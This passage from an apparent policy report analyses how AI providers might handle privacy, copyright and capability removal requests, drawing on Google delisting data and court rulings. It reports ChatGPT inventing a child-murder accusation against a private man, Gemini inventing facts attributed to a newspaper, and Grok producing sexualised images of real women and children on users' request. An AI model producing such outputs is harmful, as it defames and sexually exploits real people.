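Google's staff published the largest account of how the test works in practice. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) analysed 3,231,694 links that 502,648 requesters had asked Google to delist between May 2014 and May 2019. Google delisted 44.5% of them. At least one person reviewed every request, and no decisions were automated. From January 2016 reviewers also labelled each page by type of content, and delisting rates differed greatly between types.

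| Content of the page | Share of requested links | Delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Requester's name does not appear | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Home address, contact details, personal images | 7.7% | 96.8% |
| Health, sexuality, religion, ethnicity, political affiliation | 2.5% | 92.6% |
| Crime, including acquittals | 8.6% | 48.2% |
| Requester's own posts | 9.2% | 34.4% |
| Neutral professional information | 23.9% | 20.7% |
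| Professional wrongdoing, including acquittals | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Political activity | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Other | 16.3% | 70.4% |

Decisions about contact details and sensitive facts were almost automatic, so a provider could safely give reviewers a short checklist for them, but decisions about crime required judgement. Google was also much less willing to delist misconduct at work than other crimes, in line with the regulators' concern for protecting the public. Its decisions also varied with the requester. It delisted 77.2% of links for minors, 46.5% for other private individuals, 13.2% for politicians and officials, and none for companies.

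The thousand most active requesters, 0.2% of the total, submitted 16.3% of the links and obtained 23.4% of the delistings. This implies that they succeeded with about 64% of their links, against about 41% for everyone else. Most of the thousand were law firms and reputation management agencies. They may have chosen stronger cases or known how to argue them. If the second explanation is right, ordinary people are losing requests they should win, and a form that explains the criteria would help them.

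Human review was slow at first. The median decision took 85 days in the first two months, while reviewers worked out what the criteria meant. After January 2017, the median was six days. Reviewers also caught deception that a form could not. Google delisted 150 links for a businessman convicted of benefit fraud after he sent documents that appeared to show an acquittal. He later asked Google to delist pages about a conviction for forging court documents. Reviewers then rechecked the acquittal, found that it was forged and restored all the links.

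The figures describe what Google did but can't establish whether it was right. Bertram and colleagues all worked for Google and could not publish individual pages with the reasons for each verdict. The reviewers who decided the requests also assigned the labels, so a verdict may sometimes have influenced the label.

Google has delisted a larger share of links since then. By February 2025 it had delisted just over half of the links it had ruled on (3,028,798, against 2,876,931 refused), according to its running totals. Subtracting the earlier study's figures suggests that it delisted roughly 60% of the links it ruled on after May 2019, although the two counts don't match exactly. Requests also increased, from about 119,000 in 2019 to 177,000 in 2024. In Poland, they rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search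 results* (2026).

### What OpenAI kept and what it changed

OpenAI lists nine factors for requests about ChatGPT: role in public life, accuracy, ongoing relevance, sensitivity, public interest, impact on the individual, official sources, criminal convictions or allegations, and whether the person was a child. As in the regulators' list, no single factor is decisive, though OpenAI adds that one factor can outweigh several others. Most of the differences between OpenAI's approach and the regulators' lie outside the factors themselves.

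| | Search engines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public role | Includes business people and regulated professions | Includes professional roles, if the information relates to them |
| Harm | Not required, but counts strongly | One of the nine factors, including harm that is reasonably likely |
| Journalism | Separate criterion | Considered under public interest |
| Opinion or fact | Separate criterion | Not mentioned |
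| Burden of justification | On the search engine, after a valid objection | Requester gives detailed reasons; no presumption stated |
| Effect of a successful request | Link disappears from searches on the name | Information stops appearing in ChatGPT's responses |

Dropping the distinction between opinion and fact is risky, because a chatbot can turn a columnist's insult into a statement of fact about someone, and a reviewer who checks only whether the source exists will miss the change. Leaving out the burden of justification matters less in law, because the GDPR's right to object applies to any organisation that relies on its "legitimate interests" to process data. But staff who work from OpenAI's list alone could easily forget that burden.

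OpenAI's refusal to investigate disputed facts resembles the approach in the 2022 ruling, but it is harder to justify for a chatbot. Google was linking to articles that other people had written and could not easily check their claims, whereas a chatbot writes the sentence itself. The chatbot's provider can at least look for a source, and failing to find one is useful evidence.

### When removal costs too much

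The burden of removal plays little part in decisions about search links, because hiding a link from searches for a person's name takes little work. But it is central to the test that CNIL recommends for models. The test weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person if the model reveals them against the provider's freedom to run its business, which depends on how feasible the remedy is and how much computing, staff, money and environmental damage it involves.

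In one example from CNIL, a public figure asks a provider to erase them from a large language model that gives users accurate information about public figures' roles. Retraining would be very expensive, so the provider may in principle refuse. In another, a model built for insurance companies reveals the financial settlement of a real person's claim. The provider must in principle offer a solution, even though the person had not objected to being in the training data.

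The first example combines two reasons that a reviewer should keep separate. The public's interest in knowing what public figures do is a reason to leave the answer unchanged, while the expense of retraining is only a reason not to retrain. CNIL recommends filters when retraining would be disproportionate, provided they are effective and hard to circumvent. A reviewer should therefore first decide whether the information should stop appearing, then consider what the provider can reasonably do about it. Otherwise a provider could refuse a request because retraining is expensive, even when a cheaper filter would satisfy it.

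CNIL also warns that if unlearning improves, providers may have to grant requests they can now refuse. Providers should therefore set a review date for refusals based on cost. They should also reconsider refusals based on the public interest when the person's circumstances change.

### True facts and invented ones

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving the maximum sentence of 21 years. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But he does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where ChatGPT set the story, and the age gap it gave between the two boys was close to the real one. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) then took his case to Norway's data protection authority.

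The questions about age, relevance and public role don't help with this answer, because the public has no interest in reading about murders that did not happen. noyb relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires an organisation to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. The 2022 ruling supports the same result for search engines, because a manifest and substantial inaccuracy ends the weighing of competing interests.

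Proof was harder for Holmen than for the managers in the 2022 case, who could answer specific claims in specific articles, because he had no article to answer. He could perhaps supply a certificate showing no convictions, and a provider should not expect much more from him. The provider can search for reports of the alleged murders, which would have been national news in Norway. If it finds no source for an accusation this serious, it should remove the accusation without further argument.

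It is also less obvious what a request should achieve when the chatbot's output is false. Someone hiding a true fact wants the chatbot to say less. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. For a private person, the most accurate answer will often be that the chatbot has no reliable information. Blocking Holmen's name would stop the accusation, but it would also suppress true statements about him and leave the false association in the model. The true details about his home town and children make it harder to describe what the request targets. He may well want those details kept private too, but staff should record correction and privacy as separate requests because they need different evidence.

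By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that searched the web, and noyb thought this might make the answer less likely to recur. The change doesn't settle the request, because it was not aimed at Holmen's case and the old conversation remained.

### An old conviction

Suppose Martin Keller was the finance director of a building company that collapsed in 2007. In 2008 a court acquitted him of stealing from the staff pension fund but convicted him of false accounting and gave him a suspended sentence. He now works as a gardener. In 2026 he asks a search engine to delist two newspaper reports, one from 2007 about both charges and one from 2008 about the verdict.

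The 2007 report is easier to decide on. It covers an early stage of the proceedings and leaves readers thinking that Keller may have stolen from his colleagues' pensions. Keller sends the judgment to the search engine, which delists the report.

The reviewer should probably grant Keller's request. The 2008 report is accurate, so the decision depends on whether showing it under his name is still strictly necessary. The offence was serious and he committed it as a company director, which favours keeping the link. The 18 years that have passed, his suspended sentence and his job, in which he handles nobody's money, favour removing it. The reviewer should also check whether the conviction is "spent", meaning that national law treats it as over after a set time. Google considered this early on, according to 9to5Google's *Google reveals 'Right to be forgotten' criteria and announces advisory panel*.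 Google's past decisions also suggest that a change of career matters. It delisted nude images of a webcam performer who had left the industry, but refused a request from a person sentenced to prison for managing companies while under bankruptcy restrictions.

The result could be reversed if Keller were raising money for a new company, because the public-interest test protects potential investors who would search his name. The search engine should then keep the 2008 report and still delist the 2007 one, or at least rank the verdict above it.

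Suppose a chatbot, asked who Martin Keller is, answers that he went to prison for stealing from a pension fund. The judgment proves that he did not go to prison and that the court acquitted him of theft, so the provider must remove both false claims, whatever he does for a living. The true part is that a court convicted him of an offence as finance director, and the provider must weigh that in the same way as the search link. If he is a gardener, the provider should remove that part too.

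If Keller is seeking investors, the provider can try to make the model answer accurately that in 2008 a court convicted him of false accounting, gave him a suspended sentence and acquitted him of theft. A search engine can't do this because it can't rewrite a newspaper report. The accurate answer would inform investors better than the 2007 article and treat Keller more fairly. Simply refusing his request would leave the false version in place, so the decision form needs a box for "correct" as well as "grant" and "refuse".

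### Hidden under the name, findable otherwise

After the search engine grants Keller's request, a search for his name will not show the 2008 report, but a search for the company's name still can. This compromise protects him from casually curious neighbours and employers, while a historian of the company loses little. The Article 29 Working Party relied on this when it argued that delisting would have a very limited effect on freedom of expression.

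A chatbot that retrieves web pages can copy the arrangement fairly closely. The provider can drop the report from the retrieved pages when a question names Keller and keep it when a question concerns the company. But a user might ask who the company's finance director was, get Keller's name, and then ask what else is known about him. The last question is about Keller even though it doesn't name him, so the rule has to apply whenever the conversation turns to him, including in any further searches the chatbot runs on its own.

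For facts in the weights, the equivalent would be a model that does not produce the conviction when given Keller's name but does name him when asked who was convicted after the company's collapse. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* found that models can show this asymmetry. It would be a failed removal for a private phone number, but for Keller's conviction it is roughly what the search compromise calls for. The finding doesn't show that a developer can produce the asymmetry on purpose, for one fact about one person, and keep it stable when users rephrase their questions.

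An output filter is a more practical way to attempt it. The filter could compare the question with the draft answer and remove the conviction only if the user had asked about Keller. But that requires a list of people and the facts to hide about them. CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have objected, because it worries about the list's security and about outsiders using changes in the outputs to work out who is on it. Although a general rule can catch phone numbers and home addresses, it can't distinguish Keller's old conviction from a minister's recent one. Requests that depend on weighing competing interests will therefore need a list, protected as CNIL asks.

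OpenAI's description of its remedy doesn't limit it to questions about the person. If a provider removes a fact from every answer, a user researching the company's collapse won't see it either, and the argument that delisting barely affects access to information no longer applies. A requester therefore needs a stronger case for a wider remedy. A provider could reasonably refuse to remove Keller's conviction from answers about the company and still agree to keep it out of answers about him.

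## Deciding requests about works

Reviewing a copyright notice is simpler than reviewing Martin Keller's request, which requires weighing his privacy against an investor's need to know. Google says its staff check that a notice about search results is complete, look for other problems and, if they find none, delist the address. They do not have to decide whether the page infringes. AI providers may want to adopt this procedure because it is fast and cheap. But it relies on each notice identifying a particular copy, and courts disagree about whether a model contains copies at all.

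### Checking the notice instead of the claim

Under section 512, a service has little to gain from looking closely at a claim. Acting on a complete notice preserves its safe harbour even if the claim was wrong, and the uploader generally cannot sue it for a removal made in good faith. If it rejects the notice because the use looks lawful and a court later disagrees, it may lose that protection. Whether a notice is complete does matter legally, because a seriously defective one generally doesn't count as evidence that the service knew of the infringement. The Cox ruling has made it less risky to reject a notice, but it hasn't given services a reason to judge claims.

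The volume of notices also rules out judging each one. Google's public count of the addresses that rightsholders had asked it to delist passed 10 billion in late 2024 and reached about 15 billion a year later. That is more than 150 addresses a second. A single day at that rate brings in more addresses than people asked Google to delist under European privacy law in more than ten years. If Google's staff spent one minute on each address in a year's copyright notices, it would need roughly 46,000 full-time reviewers. (The count covers requests, including some for pages that Google refused to delist or had never indexed.)

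Formal checking therefore lets a film studio get thousands of pirated copies out of search results without arguing about each one. It also lets some faulty notices through, and even a complete, honest notice can target a lawful use. American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", for example in criticism or parody. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market, none of which a reviewer can assess just by checking that a form was filled in correctly.

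*Lenz v. Universal* put some of the responsibility on the sender of a takedown notice. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal sent YouTube a takedown notice, and YouTube removed the video. Lenz eventually got it restored and sued Universal for misrepresentation. Universal's reviewer had considered how prominent the song was, but not whether the video was fair use. In 2015 the appeals court held that a sender must consider fair use before sending a notice, because the notice has to state a good-faith belief that the law does not authorise the use, and the law authorises fair use.

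The duty is easy to satisfy, since the same ruling protects senders who make honest mistakes. It is also unclear how the duty applies to automated notices. The judges first suggested that software might do part of the fair use review, then deleted the passage when they amended their opinion in 2016. The duty binds only the sender, so a service can act on a complete notice without considering fair use itself.

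That division of labour is harder to defend for a chatbot. A publisher that reports a chatbot for printing a whole song can consider whether that answer was fair use, but not whether the filter the provider builds in response will also block a later user who wants two lines for a review. Only the provider knows both what its filter blocks and what its users ask for. It therefore has to consider fair use when it designs the filter, even if it never does so for individual notices.

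### The copy used for training

A rightsholder who complains about a model may be objecting to the copy the developer made for training, memorised text in the weights, or an answer a user received. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises lawyers for treating "training" as a single act. When a developer collects and cleans texts, it makes ordinary copies on disks. The copies made while training runs are mostly transient, and the saved model is separate from both kinds of copy.

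The copy on disk is the easiest to find, but deleting it won't change what the model says. Disputes over it mostly concern permission and payment. In the United States they depend on whether the copying is fair use, which the courts have not settled. In 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training with books, in cases where the books did not reappear in the outputs. *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters's win over Ross Intelligence, a former legal-research rival, finding that copying to build training data was not fair use. Ross's product was a search tool that competed directly with Thomson Reuters and did not generate text, so the ruling may not apply to chatbots. *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle* (Cooke,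 2026) reports that all the American music industry's lawsuits against AI companies still depend on the fair-use question.

EU law's exception for text and data mining lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the CJEU, thinks this exception generally covers the training of language models. He gave that view for completeness in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026), where he considered the training questions hypothetical and reserved the right to refine his views on such points.

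A provider can deal sensibly with a complaint about the training copy without resolving any of this. It can agree to leave the work out of future training and pass any demand for payment to its lawyers. But it should tell the rightsholder plainly that these steps won't change how the current model behaves.

### Memorised text in the weights

In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled that memorised lyrics in a model's weights are copies. GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, had sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes GEMA's argument that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot gave large parts of them word for word in answer to simple questions. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case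 summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court rejected a claim that crediting authors with garbled versions of their lyrics had violated their personality rights. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, MME (2026) reports.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London had ruled the other way in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, argued that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. It had already dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could count as an infringing "article", but only if it contained a copy. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, Stable Diffusion's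 weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich judges found that the lyrics were in the model, whereas the London judge found that the photographs were not. She also rejected the argument that copying during training was enough to make the finished model a copy. Her reasoning seems to leave room for a claim against a model shown to have memorised a particular photograph. In December 2025, Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", according to Tobitt (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* puts the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026.

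The Munich court extended its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The case covered six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Conventus Law, GEMA typed in the lyrics, a style tag and the title, and left the melody, harmony and rhythm to the model. Lyrics constrain where the stresses fall, but many tunes fit the same stresses. The output contained the original melody, and the judges concluded that it could only have come from the model.

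Suno replied that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The judges considered this irrelevant, because GEMA claimed only that the model held these six songs, and research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training set. They also rejected Suno's objection that a copy needs a stable, addressable place in storage. They compared the model to an image file whose information is scattered, and to an MP3, which discards detail but still contains the song. Suno can appeal the ruling.

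The strongest part of this ruling is its method of looking for memorisation only in what the model added to the user's input. Its treatment of repeated attempts is weaker. GEMA repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times, and the judges held that one matching output per work was enough, because repetition changes neither the model nor the prompt. One match is reasonable evidence that a melody is in the weights, since a model would not produce a whole tune by chance in 176 tries. It is much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user would hear the melody, which matters more for deciding how urgent a request is.

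Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* reports that most legal scholars agree with the Munich court that memorisation is copying. A minority, including Leistner and Antoine, objects that nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the first Munich ruling stretched "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope and undermined the exception for data mining. The *Suno* ruling strengthens the complaint about data mining. The judges held that the exception covers copies made for analysis but not works that end up in the weights. They added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Szpunar's view that the exception generally allows training is hard to reconcile with that ruling, unless memorisation turns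 out to be rare or preventable.

The dispute affects which remedy a provider can offer. A good filter may be enough if only outputs infringe, but if the weights are themselves a copy, a filter leaves that copy in place. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised that developers cannot easily take training data out of a model, but still made providers responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests some mix of filters, licences and retraining for later versions.

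Moving the servers might help developers in some countries. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that if Getty wins its appeal, downloadable weights would count as imported into the UK, but a web version running on servers abroad presumably would not. This would do little for a photographer, whose pictures would be just as available to British users. Moving the servers may not help in Germany, because the *Suno* ruling treats offering people there a model with memorised works as a separate infringement.

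### What the user receives

An output is the most practical thing to complain about, because a reviewer can compare it with the original. In the *Getty* case, a filter resolved the claim about Stable Diffusion's outputs. Stability blocked the prompts that produced them, and Getty then dropped the claim during the trial.

*Like Company v Google* will be the CJEU's first ruling on generative AI. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites and says Google's Gemini chatbot reused their articles. Its claim rests on the separate right EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications, so the ruling will not automatically apply to song lyrics or novels. The Budapest court referred its questions in April 2025, the judges heard the case in March 2026, and Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

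Szpunar's advice concerns answers that Gemini writes from pages it has just retrieved. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), explains that anyone may repeat the facts in an article. Whether an answer infringes the publisher's reproduction right depends on whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, and whether the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) notes that paraphrasing is not in itself a defence.

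Like Company's own example probably fails this test. A user asked Gemini to summarise an article about Kozsó, a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, gave its dimensions and reported the critics' objections, none of which was in the article. A publisher may have good reason to object when a chatbot attributes invented facts to its newspaper, but that is a complaint about accuracy. A reviewer who treats it as a copyright request will probably refuse it without addressing the inaccuracy.

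Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken suitable measures to counter such use credibly and effectively. The *Suno* judges were stricter and held the company directly liable because its model had memorised the songs and reproduced them in response to open-ended prompts. They refused it the EU safe harbour for hosts, which protects services that store other people's content, because Suno's model had created the outputs itself. Conventus Law reads the ruling as leaving open the case of a provider whose model doesn't memorise works, or produces them only when the user steers it towards them. A court would have to assess that provider as an intermediary.

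### Complaint channels for models

Some arrangements already resemble takedown. In 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic because its chatbot Claude reproduced their lyrics. In January 2025 a federal judge in California approved an agreement that settled part of the dispute. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply similar ones to new models. If the guardrails are not working, the publishers may notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate promptly and reply in detail, saying either how and when it will fix the problem or that it does not intend to. The agreement did not cover training, and in March 2025 the judge refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics.

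The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, opens a similar channel to many more people. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it while Meta refused. Signatories to the copyright chapter promise to adopt proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that infringe by reproducing training content, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. They also promise to name a contact point and accept electronic complaints from rightsholders, including collecting societies such as GEMA. Complaints must be precise and supported by evidence, and the company must handle them diligently and within a reasonable time unless they are manifestly unfounded or repeat earlier ones.

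| | Section 512 notice | Concord agreement | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Copyright owners and their agents | The publishers in the lawsuit | Affected rightsholders and their representatives |
| Subject of the complaint | A copy at a given location | Guardrails that fail to stop lyrics | A breach of the code's copyright commitments |
| Required response | Quick removal or delisting | Investigation and a detailed written reply | Diligent handling within a reasonable time |
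| What the company gains | Safe harbour | A narrower dispute in court | A way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |

Under the newer arrangements, a complaint is about a failed safeguard, so the provider has to find out why it failed. This takes longer than removing a file, but one repair can cover a publisher's entire catalogue. Neither arrangement gives the provider immunity. The *Suno* judges quoted the code's provision that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". The Concord agreement also worked between a few large companies with lawyers and a judge already hearing the case, but a songwriter who gets an unhelpful reply through the EU channel has to start a new lawsuit or complain to a regulator.

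*From safe harbours to AI harbours* (Lin and Guan, 2025) proposes giving AI companies a safe harbour modelled on section 512. A company's immunity would depend on meeting duties that fit its role. Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from. Model developers would curate datasets, reduce memorisation and watermark outputs. Companies that offer a model to users would filter outputs, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers. A new AI Division in the US Copyright Office would certify companies, audit them and endorse technical standards developed with the industry.

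The proposal is sensible in that it gives providers a reason to invest in safeguards, but compliance would be harder to judge than it is under section 512. A host can tell whether it removed a file in time. It is much harder to tell whether a developer has reduced memorisation enough, and an auditor would need tests that the industry has not agreed on. Users are also at risk, because if immunity depends on filtering and companies can't lose it by filtering too much, they will block quotations and parodies to be safe. Section 512 addresses excessive blocking through the counter-notice, and an AI safe harbour would need a replacement for it.

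A more basic objection is that a model has no address to put in a notice. Mass Law Blog's *A Postscript to my AI Series* (2024) concludes that copyright owners cannot use takedown notices against AI models because outsiders cannot find or identify the data. It found no major AI case based on section 512(c), the part of the statute that covers hosts. The *Suno* judges' view that a copy needs no address doesn't resolve the objection, since they were deciding what counts as a copy under European law, not what an American notice must contain.

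The objection is probably right as a reading of section 512, but a new law could require different information. A rightsholder could supply the work's text, a prompt and the resulting output, and the provider could compare future outputs with that text, much as YouTube's matching system compares uploads with rightsholders' files. However, the provider could not act on such a notice without judgment, as a host can when given an address that identifies exactly what to remove and, by implication, what to leave alone. Because a prompt and an output show only one failure, somebody would still have to decide how much similar material the provider should block, which requires more than checking that a form is complete.

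### One songwriter, four complaints

Suppose a publisher sends a chatbot provider a notice on behalf of Ines Falk, a songwriter, asking that the chatbot stop using "any content relating to her work". The notice gives four examples. The chatbot printed the lyrics of her song "The Last Tram to Linden", summarised the song, wrote a new song in her style, and invented a story about Aunt Ottilie, a tram conductor who appears in several of her songs and a picture book. The notice is complete, and the publisher has shown that it represents Falk. If staff checked only those two things, they would grant all four complaints.

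Staff begin with the lyrics, asking the chatbot for the words of the song ten times with web search off. Nine of the answers give at least 27 of the 32 lines correctly. The prompt contained only the title, so the text must have come from the model. A nearly complete copy replaces the original for most readers, so the provider should stop these answers. If the lyrics had appeared only with search on, the provider would instead need to keep the chatbot from copying them from the page it retrieved, and the publisher might also want to send that website a takedown notice.

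The block should count only the lines that the model adds to what the user pastes in. Someone who pastes in the first verse and asks for the rest is still asking the model for most of the song, but someone who pastes in all 32 lines and asks what a word means gets nothing from the model's memory. That second user may be a choir director with a licence, or Falk herself. The provider should also allow a line or two in a discussion of the song. American law sets no number of words that is always safe to quote, so any threshold is the provider's own estimate and will sometimes be wrong. If a parody borrows the opening line, a person should review it before anyone adds it to the filter.

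Staff should refuse the complaint about the summary, which describes in three sentences how a woman misses the last tram, walks home and decides to leave the city. Those are the song's ideas and events, and they wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants to hear or sing it. Staff would decide differently if the "summary" went through the song line by line and kept its images and turns of phrase. They should also treat a full English translation the same way as the lyrics, since the right to translate a work belongs to its copyright owner.

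The provider can also refuse the complaint about style. Copyright does not give Falk exclusive rights to short lines, Hanover street names or melancholy endings. Staff should still compare the new song with her catalogue before they refuse, because a request for a style can lead the model to reproduce memorised passages. If they find four consecutive lines from an existing song, they should treat those lines as copied lyrics and take no action on the rest of the new song. A filter on the words "in the style of Ines Falk" would not catch those lines if a user asked for them in another way.

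Deciding about Aunt Ottilie takes the most legal judgement. American courts can protect a character separately from the work in which it appears if the character is distinctive and has consistent, recognisable traits. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), an appeals court applied this test to the Batmobile. A conductor who is only named in one song would almost certainly fail it. Aunt Ottilie has a plausible case for protection because she keeps her green coat, her wooden leg and her habit of refusing fares from anyone who is crying through several songs and a picture book. The picture book strengthens that case if the chatbot can also draw.

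Even then, the provider should not block Aunt Ottilie's name. A parent may ask which book she comes from, and a critic may want to compare her with other conductors in children's literature. The provider should only stop the chatbot from writing new stories or drawing pictures that reproduce the character, and let it answer questions about her. If the provider's lawyers are unsure whether she qualifies, staff can block the lyrics that day and tell the publisher they are still considering the character.

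## Deciding requests about capabilities

Ines Falk can point to a song she owns and a chatbot that prints it, but a government that wants a model to stop explaining how to make a toxin has no specific item to point to, and often no complaint from a particular person. No individual has a right to have a general skill removed from a model, and removing one hurts everyone who uses it for something good. The loss is wider than when a search engine delists an old report about Martin Keller and investors lose one newspaper article. A provider that makes a chatbot useless on toxins fails poison-centre nurses, farmers and chemistry teachers, whom nobody consulted.

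The tests for people and works therefore offer little help. The closest precedents are the rules platforms write for themselves and the removal demands governments send them. Like a capability request, a platform's rule can cover a whole subject, and people can invoke it without owning anything.

### Orders, legal requests and house rules

Large platforms sort government demands by the authority behind them. They must normally obey a court order or appeal it. In a legal request, a police force, ministry or regulator says that material breaks the law. The platform's lawyers check whether it does and whether the sender has the power to demand removal, since some agencies can issue binding orders without a court. An agency can also, like any user, report that a post breaks the platform's own rules.

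The rule an item breaks affects how widely it is removed. Google and Meta generally check a reported item against their own rules first, and remove it worldwide if it breaks them. If it breaks only a national law, they usually hide it just in that country. Under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, an order against illegal content must state its legal basis, the reasons for it, where the item is, which territory the order covers and how to challenge it. A report under a platform's own rules needs none of these, which makes it attractive to an agency with a weak legal case. In the year to May 2022, London's Metropolitan Police sent platforms 286 requests to review or remove drill music, a style of rap, and obtained 255 removals. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, uncovered those figures after Meta removed one track at the force's request. The Board overturned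 that removal.

An AI provider can sort demands in the same way, but it can't always limit the result to one country. It can switch on an output filter only for users in France, but users everywhere share the same model weights, so removing a capability from the weights to satisfy one government removes it for everyone. The provider should therefore normally respond to a national order with a national filter, unless it would have removed the capability from the weights anyway.

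Two US government actions in 2026 show the difference between an order and a request. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to involve a weakness in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*,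 reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A company can in principle refuse a government's request, but this may be hard if the same government buys its products and regulates its exports. Customers who lose access can't tell whether the government ordered the change or only requested it unless the provider tells them, so the provider should record which it was and tell customers when the law allows.

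### Sexualised images of real people

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025, many users began replying to women's photographs by telling Grok to show the women in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results in the same threads, and some showed children. On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images with Grok in replies. This reduced the number of people who could make the pictures, but Grok would still produce them for subscribers.

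Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that weekend. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later. X then said it would stop Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, partly to establish whether X had assessed the risks before it added Grok's features.

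Each woman could have reported each picture, and the American Take It Down Act gives victims a right to have platforms remove intimate images, but individual reports could not keep up with a system that made new pictures on demand. The regulators needed X to change what Grok would generate, which makes this a capability request. It was unusually easy to decide because the victims were identifiable, the harm was plain, and hardly anyone had a good reason to alter a stranger's photograph to make them appear undressed.

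The EU later wrote a ban on nudification apps into the AI Act. Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who steered the amendments, led the effort, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It forbids anyone to sell, deploy or use an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

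For a general-purpose image generator, compliance depends on its safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical measures, such as abuse detection, to prevent this material. A provider will struggle to apply the exception for consent, because a user can claim to be the woman in the photograph and the system can't check, so most providers will probably block all such requests. A performer who wants to edit her own publicity pictures would lose out, as might a patient who wants to preview reconstructive surgery, but these losses are small compared with the harm that blocking prevents.

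The wording leaves a gap, because many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis, and such pictures may show neither intimate parts nor explicit activity. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the guidelines are final, a provider would be wise to keep its own rule that also covers revealing clothing. It is also unclear what would count as an adequate safeguard for an open-weight image model, which comes without a filter.

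### Hazardous biological knowledge

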